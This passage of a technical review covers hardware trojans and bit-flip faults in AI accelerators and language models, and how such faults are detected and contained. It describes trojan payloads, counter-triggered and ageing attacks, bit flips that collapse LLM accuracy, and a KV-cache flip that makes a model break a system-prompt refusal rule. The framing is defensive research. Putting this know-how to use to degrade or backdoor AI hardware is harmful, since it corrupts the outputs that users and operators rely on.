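Delay measurements can focus on one part of the chip, so there is less trojan-free circuitry to mask a small trojan's effect. In a clock sweep, the tester raises the clock speed until a particular path fails, which shows how long signals take to travel along it. An earlier version of this test compared the delays with those of a golden chip. *LASCA* replaces the golden chip with a model, trained using clock sweeps, that predicts each path's delay from its gates and wiring. The method assumes that the foundry is the attacker and that the design it received was clean.

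Area is easiest to check on an FPGA, where the design software reports the exact number of LUTs and manufacturing variation doesn't affect the count. The owner can compile the same design with a trusted copy of the tools and compare the two counts. On an ordinary chip, the surest check is to remove the layers one by one, photograph them and compare the photographs with the layout. This destroys the chip and is slow and expensive, so a tester can check only a few samples.

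### "Undetectable" by which test?

Several papers describe their trojans as undetectable or well hidden, but how far each claim can be trusted depends on the test behind it. Clements and Lao call their trojan "undetectable under the test data", which is true of their software experiment. They had no circuit, so they couldn't test whether inspection or measurements of area and power would expose it. Ahmed and colleagues' claim is similarly narrow and covers only FINN's built-in simulation.

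The DVCon researchers write that their trojans have "high concealment", citing seven days of random simulation and small increases in area and power, but their own formal checks found every one in well under a second. They also call the 96.96% accuracy of the mildest payload still acceptable. That drop would be easy to notice once the trojan had fired, because the clean network makes only about one mistake in 280 images. Three mistakes in 150 images would already give a tester good reason for suspicion.

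Claims about detectors are also limited in scope. Duque Antón and colleagues guarantee that their method detects any trojan whose trigger has memory, but only in the version of the design they check. SALTY's high scores are for serial ports and old test circuits.

### Matching the test to the trojan

The best test depends mostly on when the payload acts:

| Payload | Most useful test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
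| Always corrupts weights, activations or logits | Exact comparison | The first inference may already show a mismatch |
| Corrupts them after a count, or lets weights drift | Formal comparison of two copies | The tool doesn't have to wait for the trojan to fire |
| Lowers confidence without changing the answer | Exact comparison of the logits | Accuracy stays the same |
| Alters data in the memory controller | Known data written and read back, or a formal rule | The data should come back unchanged |
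| Disturbs the clock or slows a path | Exact comparison at full speed, and delay measurement | A slow test gives signals extra time to arrive |

The ageing attack passes every comparison of outputs on a new chip.

The attacker's position limits which of these tests the buyer can use. If another firm supplies a circuit block with its source code, the buyer can apply both kinds of formal verification. Without the source code, the buyer can only test the block's behaviour. That restriction matters less for a memory controller, whose correct behaviour is easy to describe, than for a complete accelerator.

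If an altered compiler inserts the trojan, the owner can use the network's software model as a golden reference, because it predates compilation. The owner should also inspect the design the compiler produced, since the original model contains no trace of the trojan. If an insider inserts the trojan, this inspection works only if someone else does it, on the final version that goes to the foundry.

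Inspecting the design cannot reveal a change that the foundry made later, so the buyer has to test the finished chips. The best first test is exact comparison at full speed. A small trojan with a long counter is the hardest to find, because it may not fire during the run or stand out in measurements of power and delay. Photographing the layers of a few chips may then be the only way to find it.

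## Can the damage be noticed or contained while the chip is running?

A test before deployment shows only that the chip worked when it was tested. The weight drift described by Grimsholm and colleagues does most of its harm later, the ageing trojan of Heidary and Joardar takes years to do harm, and a trojan triggered by a counter may not activate until after any test has ended. The owner can catch such trojans only by checking the chip while it is in use. Sun, Halak and Kazmierski (2025), in *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Network Accelerators*, call run-time detection a final line of defence.

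Data centres already detect and contain faults in running chips because of manufacturing defects. Meta (2025), in an account of how it keeps its AI hardware reliable, describes devices that compute correctly for months and then start returning wrong results without warning. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that some of their faulty servers had passed every test when new. The methods for catching defects also work against trojans. However, a defect usually affects a single chip, while an attacker can put the same fault into every chip, including those that do the checking.

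### Duplicating the most vulnerable circuits

Sun and colleagues at the University of Southampton studied accelerators with approximate arithmetic, which is common in small devices. An approximate multiplier shortens its inputs before multiplying them, which saves area and energy but makes the product slightly wrong. These accelerators use more precise circuits for the centre of each feature map, where a traffic sign usually appears, and less precise ones for the edges.

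They trained three compact image classifiers, MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and GhostNet, on greyscale German traffic signs. They then put a trojan into one processing element at a time. It fires on a value in a feature map, so it is input-triggered, but the results describe the network while the payload is acting:

| Layer attacked | Payload | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4–9% |
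| Convolution, batch normalization or fully connected | Makes a precise multiplier less precise | 4–14% |
| Max pooling, edges | Picks the smallest value instead of the largest | 8–12% |
| Max pooling, centre | Picks the smallest value instead of the largest | 16–35% |
| ReLU6, edges | Outputs values outside the normal range | 68–73% |
| ReLU6, centre | Outputs values outside the normal range | 73–91% |
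| Classification | Picks the lowest logit instead of the highest | 100% |

(Batch normalization rescales the values in a feature map. Max pooling shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small square. ReLU6 is a ReLU that also caps values at 6.)

Accuracy drops most when the classification layer is attacked, as expected, because the class with the lowest logit is almost never the right one. But the table compares different payloads as much as different layers. Making one multiplier less precise is a mild fault, and flipping the top bit of every product in a convolutional layer might do far more damage.

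Based on these results, Sun and colleagues protected the classification, ReLU6 and max pooling layers in two ways. One design builds three copies of each vulnerable element, except the max pooling elements that process the edges, and uses the majority's output. The other design uses less hardware. It adds two checking elements of each type, which repeat the work of one ordinary element at a time. If the ordinary element's output differs from the majority's, a spare replaces it. A full round of checks takes 52 to 148 clock cycles, or at most about 1.5 microseconds with a 100 MHz clock.

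| Design | Images misclassified with a trojan | Extra logic |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | – |
| Three copies | 9–14% | 6–10% |
| Rotating check | 5–14% | 0.2–0.4% |

Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows about the protection and moves the trojan to the most damaging place left. The remaining errors are about as large as those from the unprotected layers in the first table. The rotating check did slightly better than three copies because it also covers the edge elements in max pooling. The check added 128 FPGA logic blocks to each accelerator.

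For comparison, they report a 99% overhead for majority voting on every element. That looks too low, since using three copies of each element should add about 200%.

Both designs assume a single trojan in a single element, inserted while a company assembles the chip from its blocks or while a foundry makes it. If an attacker alters an element and its copy in the same way, those two can outvote the correct one. More copies help against a few such changes, but not against a trojan that the supplier put into the element's original design, because every copy then contains it and the copies all agree. The copies also receive the same inputs, so comparing them can't reveal a weight or activation that a trojan corrupted earlier. The accuracy figures come from software simulations that Sun and colleagues checked against the circuit design.

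### Protecting only the sensitive weights

A designer can also store each weight three times and take a majority vote on every bit, which adds 200% to the storage. FKeras, the tool by Weng and colleagues, helps to choose which bits deserve this. It scores weights by the curvature of the loss, using the Hessian, a table that records how the slope for each weight changes when any other weight changes. For a million weights the table would have a trillion entries, so FKeras calculates only the few directions in which the loss curves most sharply. The list of scores is

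score = λ₁(v₁ · θ)v₁ + λ₂(v₂ · θ)v₂ + …,

where θ is the list of all weights, each v is one of these directions, and λ is the curvature along it. Suppose there are two weights, 3 and 1, and that the curvature is 4 along the first weight and 1 along the second. Their scores are 4 × 3 = 12 and 1 × 1 = 1. FKeras ranks the top bits of all weights by score, then the second bits, and so on down to the lowest.

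Weng and colleagues tried selective protection on a small network for a particle detector at CERN. Radiation flips about one bit every 15 seconds, and the chip reloads its weights every four hours, so 960 flips can build up between reloads. In the medium-sized version of the network, 63.5% of the weight bits were sensitive, and protecting only those prevented every error in the simulation. Storing the sensitive bits three times would increase weight storage by 127%, compared with 200% for storing every bit three times. In the large version, where 6.55% of the bits were sensitive, the increase would be about 13%.

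This experiment supports selective protection more than it supports the ranking. Weng and colleagues identified the sensitive bits by flipping each bit separately, not by using the score. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the score's correlation with the true damage was 0.68, and sorting the bits by position did equally well. They counted a bit as sensitive if flipping it changed even one of 8,313 correct predictions, and 82.72% of that network's bits met this standard. An owner who could accept a few extra errors would have far fewer bits to protect.

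The flips were also random, whereas a trojan on a wire that carries all three copies could corrupt them together, and one placed after the vote could alter the result. The project that ISLAB/CAISR proposed for drifting weights would also measure detection speed, false alarms and overhead, but it was still only a proposal in October 2025.

Later research applied the same idea to whole layers. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected random faults into three language models. Layers whose output is larger than their input tended to dampen errors, while layers that shrink the data amplified them. The researchers therefore checked only the layers that shrink the data or keep its size, which account for 31% to 32% of the matrix arithmetic. This recovered 80% to 90% of the accuracy lost to the faults. The figure could be lower against an attacker, who can target the unchecked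 layers.

### Checking a matrix product by its sums

The check that Huang and colleagues used dates from 1984 and relies on a simple property of matrix multiplication. Suppose that the last layer of the cat-and-dog network processes two images at once. The activations are 11 and 4 for the first image, and 3 and 5 for the second. In matrix form, with one row per image, the layer computes

(11, 4; 3, 5) × (2, 1; 1, 3) = (26, 23; 11, 18),

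where a semicolon starts a new row. The logits and their column sums are:

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 26 | 23 |
| Second image | 11 | 18 |
| Column sum | 37 | 41 |

The chip can also calculate the column sums without using the logits. It adds the two images' activations first, which gives 14 and 9, and multiplies the totals by the weights:

cat: 2 × 14 + 1 × 9 = 37

dog: 1 × 14 + 3 × 9 = 41

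If a payload raises the first image's "dog" logit from 23 to 33, that column adds up to 51 instead of 41, which exposes the error.

Row sums work the same way. The first row should add up to 49, but now adds up to 59. The error is where the affected row and column meet, and both sums are 10 too high, so the chip can correct the logit by subtracting 10. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes a version that needs only row sums. It calculates a second sum for each row, in which each number is multiplied by its position, here 1 × 26 + 2 × 23 = 72. The error raises this sum by 20 and the ordinary sum by 10, and dividing 20 by 10 shows that the error is in position 2. The method assumes at most one error per row, which is reasonable for random faults but not for a trojan that corrupts many values.

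The check adds little computation, and the amount grows more slowly with matrix size than the computation for the product. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the check needs about one multiplication for every 4,096 that the product needs. Huang and colleagues point out that it also needs extra memory accesses, which often limit a language model's speed.

With integers the two sums match exactly unless something is wrong. Floating-point sums differ slightly even on a healthy chip because of rounding, so the chip has to ignore small differences. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured how large these differences get in 20,000 clean multiplications on an NVIDIA T4 GPU. The numbers were in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI. Khosla then set a threshold that should give one false alarm per million multiplications, and flipped single bits in the results:

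| Bit flipped | Caught |
|---|---|
| Exponent | 304 of 400 |
| Sign | 156 of 200 |
| Upper fraction bits | 10 of 200 |
| Lowest fraction bits | 0 of 200 |

Before collecting any data, Khosla set a target of 90% for the exponent bits, but the check reached 76%. Real defects can be even harder to catch. According to Khosla, Ma and colleagues tried matrix checksums on 15 faulty servers, and the checksums missed the errors on 14.

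Some designs deliberately ignore more errors. *ReaLM* (2025) describes a circuit that tracks computing errors in a language model and avoids repeating a calculation when the errors are unlikely to matter. This saves work if the errors are random faults, but it discards good evidence if the owner is looking for a trojan on an integer chip.

A matrix checksum also misses a weight that was wrong before the multiplication if the chip uses that same weight to calculate the expected sum. Suppose drift has changed the first weight from 2 to 3. The first image's logits become 37 and 23, which add up to 60, and the row sums calculated from the drifted weights also give 60. The owner can fix this by adding up the weights in the original model file and storing those totals. They still give an expected sum of 49, which doesn't match 60, so the check detects the error.

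Errors can also cancel. Swapping the logits 26 and 23 leaves the row sum at 49, although here the column sums would change. The check covers only the multiplication, so it can't detect errors in ReLU, max pooling or the final comparison, where Sun and colleagues' payloads did the most damage. These circuits are small and take little extra hardware to duplicate. Combining checksums on the matrix arithmetic with duplicates of the other circuits should therefore cover much more than either method alone, with modest overhead.

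### Known answers at regular intervals

An owner can also periodically send the chip a few stored images and compare the logits with stored correct ones. This tests the whole path from memory to output. The comparison should run on another machine, since a faulty chip may also compare numbers incorrectly. Ma and colleagues always ran theirs on the healthy server.

Meta runs similar tests on its whole fleet. One program tests machines during maintenance and reaches all of them every 45 to 60 days. Another runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside ordinary work and covers the fleet in days. The cloud platform in Ma and colleagues' study trains a small language model on each server and compares the results with precomputed values. It repeats its tests whenever a customer returns a server.

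The time between tests limits how long a trojan can do harm unnoticed. If a persistent payload starts at a random moment and the tests are 50 days apart, it acts for 25 days on average before the next test. Running a few test images every hour would reduce that average to half an hour and take almost no computation. These tests would detect drifting weights the first time the drift changed a logit on a test image.

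A payload that acts on every Nth inference is harder to catch, because a test image has to coincide with it. If N is 5 and the owner sends a test image as every hundredth inference, either every test coincides with the payload or none does, because 100 is a multiple of 5. Sending the test images at random moments avoids this. With N = 1,000 and one test image at a random point in every thousand inferences, about 3,000 tests give a 95% chance that at least one coincides with the payload. At 30 images a second, that takes about 28 hours, during which the trojan affects only one image in a thousand.

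Checks against known answers also miss errors that occur only with other data or under other conditions. Meta notes that silent errors depend on the data, voltage, clock speed, temperature and age of the device. Three of the 15 faulty servers that Ma and colleagues studied made no errors in one experiment, although each had failed the platform's tests. The owner should therefore vary the images and run them at full speed, while the chip is as hot and busy as usual.

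Repeating a calculation on the same chip is a weaker test, because an always-on payload would probably produce the same wrong result both times. Huang and colleagues tried repetition against random faults, having a language model generate the first token (a word or part of a word) of each answer twice. This exposed 82.2% of the harmful faults and delayed the first token by 3.37%.

Restarting the chip regularly can contain some trojans before any test finds them. A restart clears a trojan's counter if it is held in ordinary memory cells, and reloading the weights overwrites any drift that has built up in their stored values. But the owner doesn't know the count, so a restart may come too late. Restarting also can't undo physical wear.

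### Comparing chips from different suppliers

Tests with known answers check the chip only on the stored images. To check it on images it receives in use, the owner can run the same image on two chips and compare the logits. If they differ, a third chip can show which of the two is probably wrong. Running every image three times triples the computation, but having a second chip repeat one image in a thousand adds only about 0.1%. Meta describes a similar method for training, in which spare machines repeat randomly chosen steps and training stops if the results differ.

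The choice of the second chip involves a trade-off. Two chips of the same model often allow an exact comparison. Ma and colleagues' healthy servers, for example, all produced identical results. Chips from different suppliers may round floating-point numbers differently, and those differences can mask the effect of a small payload.

Identical chips may contain the same trojan, and if it is always on, they will give the same wrong answer. A trojan triggered by a counter is easier to detect by comparing the chips' outputs, because it will usually activate at different times in two chips that have processed different numbers of images.

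Buying from two brands doesn't guarantee independence either, because both may use the same foundry, third-party memory controller or compiler. The chips are independent only if the suspected attacker couldn't have reached both. For an integer network, an ordinary processor running the original software model may be a better check than another accelerator. It is slow, but fast enough for a small sample.

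### Finding the cause of a fall in accuracy

A trojan is rarely the most likely cause of a slow fall in accuracy. Suppose a car's network labels 92% of road signs correctly in June and 85% in December. Snow may have covered the signs, the chip may have aged, a random fault may have flipped a stored bit, or a trojan may be altering the weights.

The owner may not notice the drop in accuracy, because images seen in use have no labels to check the answers against. Monitoring the network's outputs helps. Meta describes recording the usual distribution of each neuron's output and raising an alarm when it changes, which takes substantial resources but is feasible on a sample. A change in how often each class is predicted can also be a sign of damage. When Ahmed and colleagues forced every answer to be class 3, that class's share rose from about 10% to 100%. But swapping two equally common classes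 would barely change the shares. An unusual distribution also doesn't identify the cause, since snow in the images changes the outputs too.

The most useful comparison is to run the December images on the software model or a trusted chip. If the model also gets 85% right and its logits match the chip's, the input data has changed and the chip is fine. If the logits differ, the fault is in the chip or in the data stored on it, and further comparisons can narrow it down:

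| Cause | Comparison that separates it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Changed input data | Same images on a trusted reference | The logits match |
| Random fault | Same images again, after reloading the weights | The errors disappear and don't return in a pattern |
| Ageing | Same images at a lower clock speed | The errors disappear, then return at full speed |
| Defect in one chip | Same images on other chips of the same model | Only one chip is wrong |
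| Trojan in the design | Same images on other chips of the same model, after the same number of inferences | All chips go wrong in the same way |

Some trojans look like the other causes. One that fires on every thousandth inference looks like a random fault when the owner repeats a single image, so the owner should record when errors occur and check whether they are regularly spaced. Drift restarts from zero after a reload, then builds up at the same pace as before. When the clock is slowed, the ageing trojan behaves like ordinary wear. It can be distinguished only because every chip with the same design and a similar workload ages unusually fast.

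Meta puts silent errors at about one fault per thousand devices, while no fully documented trojan from a foundry was known when Polian and colleagues wrote. So if one chip in a fleet starts making mistakes, a defect is by far the most likely explanation, although someone could have tampered with that chip alone. Random defects can't explain a hundred chips that start making the same mistakes after the same number of inferences. An unintentional design error still could, and ruling that out requires inspecting the circuit.

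## Do the findings carry over to large models and commercial chips?

Most of the trojans described so far attack small image classifiers, and those tested on real hardware ran on FPGAs. A commercial AI chip may run a language model with billions of weights. BERT, a language model, lost 14 points in a simulation of the ageing attack, but it is tiny by current standards. The evidence for larger models comes from experiments that corrupt a few numbers in software.

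### A few weights among billions

A larger network has more weights, so each one should matter less. This is mostly true for weights chosen at random. Huang and colleagues flipped one random bit per run in three language models with 4 to 9 billion weights. Accuracy, averaged over the three models, fell by at most 5 points on any of 13 tasks.

However, an average can hide rare, severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, each flipping about three in every 10,000 weight bits at random. The paper measures damage by perplexity, which describes how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In 26 of the trials, perplexity rose above 100, which the researchers count as catastrophic. They traced some of these failures to a single bit.

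Language models depend heavily on some individual weights, which Yu and colleagues named super weights. Each produces an extremely large activation that the model needs regardless of the input text. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set the super weights of five models to zero. Perplexity rose at least several hundredfold in all five, and the accuracy of three fell to about chance on a four-choice science test.

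Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed the two largest weights in each of five other models, with no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights don't exist in every language model. But they chose these weights by size alone, whereas Yu and colleagues looked for the weights that cause extreme activations, so the five models may have super weights that this search missed.

Flipping bits can be just as destructive. Galil and colleagues flipped the signs of two weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the model then solved none of 50 maths problems. This model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The two weights were in different subnetworks, and changing them ruined the model's answers even though many tokens skip those subnetworks. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) needed only one flip in most of their tests in *SBFA*. The altered weight stayed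 within the normal range for its layer, so a check for unusually large weights would miss it.

| Study | Model | Change | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanian and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 1 weight zeroed | Science questions | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 3 weights zeroed | Science questions | 80.8% | 25.1% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | OLMo-7B | 2 weights zeroed | Science questions | 73.3% | 60.5% |
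| Galil and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2 signs flipped | Maths problems | 78% | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, 16-bit | 1 bit flipped | General knowledge | 77% | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Gemma3-12B, 8-bit | 5 bits flipped | General knowledge | 64% | 4% |

Each question on the general knowledge test has four choices, so a model that guessed would score about 25%. A score of 0% probably means that the damaged model no longer produced valid answers. Guo and colleagues used only 100 questions and reported the most damaging of three runs, which exaggerates the effect, but not by enough to explain a fall from 77% to 0%.

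Size doesn't seem to protect a model. Galil and colleagues found no clear link between size and fragility in five families of image networks. With their simplest method, the 30-billion-weight Qwen model collapsed after two sign flips, and the 4-billion-weight version collapsed after 14. Random sign flips did much less damage, and the larger model still solved 70% of the test problems after 27 of them. But after the top exponent bit of one random weight was flipped, it solved only 6%.

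Fragility varies between model families. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) used five methods to pick bits in three language models, with 64 bits per method in each model, then flipped the bits one at a time. In Mistral-7B, 120 of the 320 flips removed at least half of the accuracy, compared with only three in Gemma-2-2B. The count for Llama-2-7B was two, but this is misleading because the model's clean accuracy was only 47.1%, so even a fall to guessing would have removed slightly less than half of it.

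All these experiments leave the arithmetic circuits intact, so they provide little evidence about a trojan inside one. If one of the 512 MAC units in an array is faulty and every layer uses the array evenly, one product in 512 is wrong, however many weights the model has. A larger model may still tolerate those errors better.

### When is a generated answer wrong?

Accuracy is simple to score for an image classifier, which outputs a single label, but a language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways, and a test may miss severe damage. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two weights in OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, yet its accuracy on the multiple-choice science questions fell by only 13 points. The test compares the probabilities the model assigns to four given answers, and the right answer can still rank highest even if the model can hardly write a sentence.

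Errors also spread differently in text. The model computes a logit for every possible next token, usually picks a token with a high logit, and adds it to the text it reads before choosing the next. Suppose a model is working out the price of three tickets at 12 dollars each. If a single circuit error makes it write "13" at the first step, it may then multiply correctly and answer 39 instead of 36.

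The model also stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a part of memory called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. An error that leaves the current token unchanged can remain in the cache and affect a later token.

The harm depends heavily on which token is wrong. Huang and colleagues took one maths problem and injected 100 faults at each of 16 points in the model's answer. At most points, the final answer was still almost always right, but at two points accuracy fell by up to 10%. They suggest that the tokens at those two points are important to the reasoning, such as a number used in a calculation, while a wrong "the" does little harm. Errors early in an answer were also harder to recover from than later ones.

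A trojan that fires on every Nth inference can affect a larger share of a language model's answers than of an image classifier's. With N = 1,000, it can make an image classifier mislabel at most one image in a thousand. But a language model runs once for each token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 1,000 runs, and nearly every answer of that length would contain an affected token. To apply to language models, the accuracy formula that fitted the image classifiers would have to use the share of *answers* affected and the chance that an affected answer becomes wrong.

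That chance depends strongly on the task. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, flipped single bits in the KV cache of Qwen3-8B. They chose the part that holds the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every user's message. Many systems compute this part once and reuse it, so one flip can affect every user. These are the results for answers that were correct before the flip, when it hit the top fraction bit of a 16-bit value:

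| Task | Answers that changed | Changed answers that became wrong | All answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs | 13% | 2.3% | 0.29% |
| Trivia questions | 0.53% | 59% | 0.31% |
| Harder multiple-choice questions | 64% | 6.0% | 3.8% |

A program can change in many ways and still work, but most changes to a trivia answer make it wrong. Overall harm was nearly the same on the two tasks, which is not apparent from either of the first two percentages.

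A fourth task had no reference answers. The system prompt told the model to refuse medical questions, and Yamamoto and Matsuura checked its replies by hand. With 11 of the 30 flips at this bit position, the model refused at least one request but then made a medical claim. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't measure this kind of failure.

The text can also change on healthy hardware. When Yamamoto and Matsuura changed only which requests the system processed together, 11% of the programs came out differently and 1.5% of the multiple-choice answers became wrong. An exact comparison of two chips therefore has to group requests the same way on both.

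Yamamoto and Matsuura found that the corrupted answers looked like ordinary mistakes, so they recommend checking the cached data instead of monitoring the output text. Such a check detects bits that flip after the chip has stored the data but, like encryption tags, misses values that a trojan corrupted before storage.

### Data-centre GPUs and custom edge chips

The maker of a custom chip is much more likely to know the network's weights than the maker of a GPU. The attack in *HAMLOCK* depends on knowing the weights, and the paper explicitly excludes commercial GPUs. Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026) extend that work to language-model accelerators in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, but they study triggered behaviour rather than a general loss of accuracy.

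In principle, the same kinds of people who could alter other chips could also alter a GPU, but they would know less about what it will run.

| | Custom edge chip | Data-centre GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Models it runs | Often one, or a few similar ones | Many, which change over the years |
| Does the maker see the weights? | Sometimes | Usually not, unless the model is public |
| Payload aimed at particular weights | Can work for as long as the model stays | May fail when the owner changes the model or its layout in memory |
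| Payload that corrupts any arithmetic | Works on every model, with varying damage | Works on every model, with varying damage |
| Chips available for comparison | Perhaps only a few, all from one supplier | Often thousands of the same model, and other brands |

Public models reduce the GPU owner's advantage because many companies build their own systems on the same few published language models. Wang and colleagues found sensitive bits in published models, then flipped the same bits in models built on them that answer questions about pictures. In the three built on Llama-2-7B, flipping any one of the 64 bits chosen by one method removed at least half of the accuracy. These bits remained sensitive even though additional training had changed the weights.

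However, Wang and colleagues located these bits by their position in the model, while a trojan works with memory addresses and data. The weight-replacing trojan of Warnecke and colleagues used a fixed list of addresses, which would no longer match the intended weights if an owner split the model among several GPUs or a software update changed its layout in memory. A payload aimed at particular weights is therefore much more plausible in a chip built for one model than in a general-purpose GPU. An attacker willing to degrade any model wouldn't have this problem on either kind of chip.

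### How long wrong results go unnoticed

Manufacturing defects in data-centre chips provide the best evidence of how long a chip can produce wrong results before anyone notices. Companies call these errors silent data corruption because the program finishes without an error message.

In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate from Google's data centres that about one chip in 1,000 corrupts data this way, which matches Meta's figure. On one widely used server platform, a few days of testing before the machines started work found only 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually identified. Later tests found 29%, and checks built into important software found 10%. Investigations of suspicious events, such as crashes, found the remaining 49%.

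Defective chips can produce correct outputs nearly all the time. Among AI accelerators that Google already knew to be faulty, the median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked computation, or about one every 45 days. The checks covered only 1% of the running time, so at a steady error rate they would catch an error on the median chip about once every 12 years.

The testing method also affects how soon a company finds a fault. According to Meta's *Silent errors* (2022), tests run during maintenance may take about six months to find corruptions, while tests that run alongside normal work can find 70% of the same corruptions within 15 days. Only the maintenance tests find the other 30%.

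Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU with wires stuck permanently at 0 or 1, which is similar to what a crude always-on trojan might do, in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*. Only 1.01% of the silent errors (those that raised no alarm) produced infinity or "not a number", the values that software most easily recognizes as wrong, so checking for these values would miss most of them. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip events changed just one bit, so the usual experiment, which flips a single bit, imitates a faulty circuit poorly.

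The delay does more harm during training, because the errors can end up in the model. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that silent corruption could affect a training run of Gemini's size every one to two weeks. Meta warns that the effects can take weeks or months to appear. When Ma and colleagues trained models on faulty servers, most of the errors were small, but the models could still end up with different weights from those trained on healthy servers. Different weights aren't necessarily worse, but if they are, the model will still perform worse after the faulty chip is replaced.

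These delays don't show that a trojan could lower accuracy by ten points for months without anyone noticing. A chip that makes one error in 45 days goes unnoticed because it does so little damage. A trojan has to act far more often to lower average accuracy, and each action gives the owner another chance to detect it. The fleet evidence is more relevant to trojans that act very rarely or wait months before acting.

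### Has anyone found one in a deployed AI chip?

None of the studies on accuracy-lowering trojans documents one in a deployed commercial AI chip. *HAMLOCK* acknowledges a lack of widespread incidents in deep-learning accelerators, but cites documented backdoors in other hardware, namely military-grade FPGAs and secure boot modules, which check a device's software when it starts.

Even the best-known FPGA case, which did not involve neural networks, is disputed. In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported that a secret key unlocked hidden functions in the ProASIC3, an FPGA with military uses. The manufacturer, Microsemi, described the functions as a factory test facility and denied having designed any feature for bypassing the user's security. The researchers had found a real means of access, but they had not proved that anyone put it there for an attack.

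In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a data-centre chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator was concerned about location tracking and remote shutdown, not reduced accuracy, and its announcement didn't identify a malicious circuit. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors.

The most famous allegation dates from 2018, when *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to server boards made by Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the story. Even if true, it would concern data theft using extra parts on a circuit board.

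Confirmed attacks on the AI supply chain have used software, which is much easier to alter than hardware. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) lists lower model accuracy among attackers' goals. Its examples of real incidents include more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face in 2024 and a fake component of the PyTorch software that stole users' data in 2022.

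The lack of a documented case is fairly good evidence against a trojan that noticeably lowers accuracy on every chip of a popular model, since many owners could compare results. It is much weaker evidence against a trojan that rarely causes faults or is present in only a few chips. Mitra and colleagues write that Google replaces most defective chips without a full diagnosis because investigating them costs too much. It sends fewer than 10% of the cases back to the manufacturers for detailed analysis, and in 36% of those the manufacturer can't reproduce the fault. If one of those chips had contained a trojan, it would probably have been recorded as a defect.
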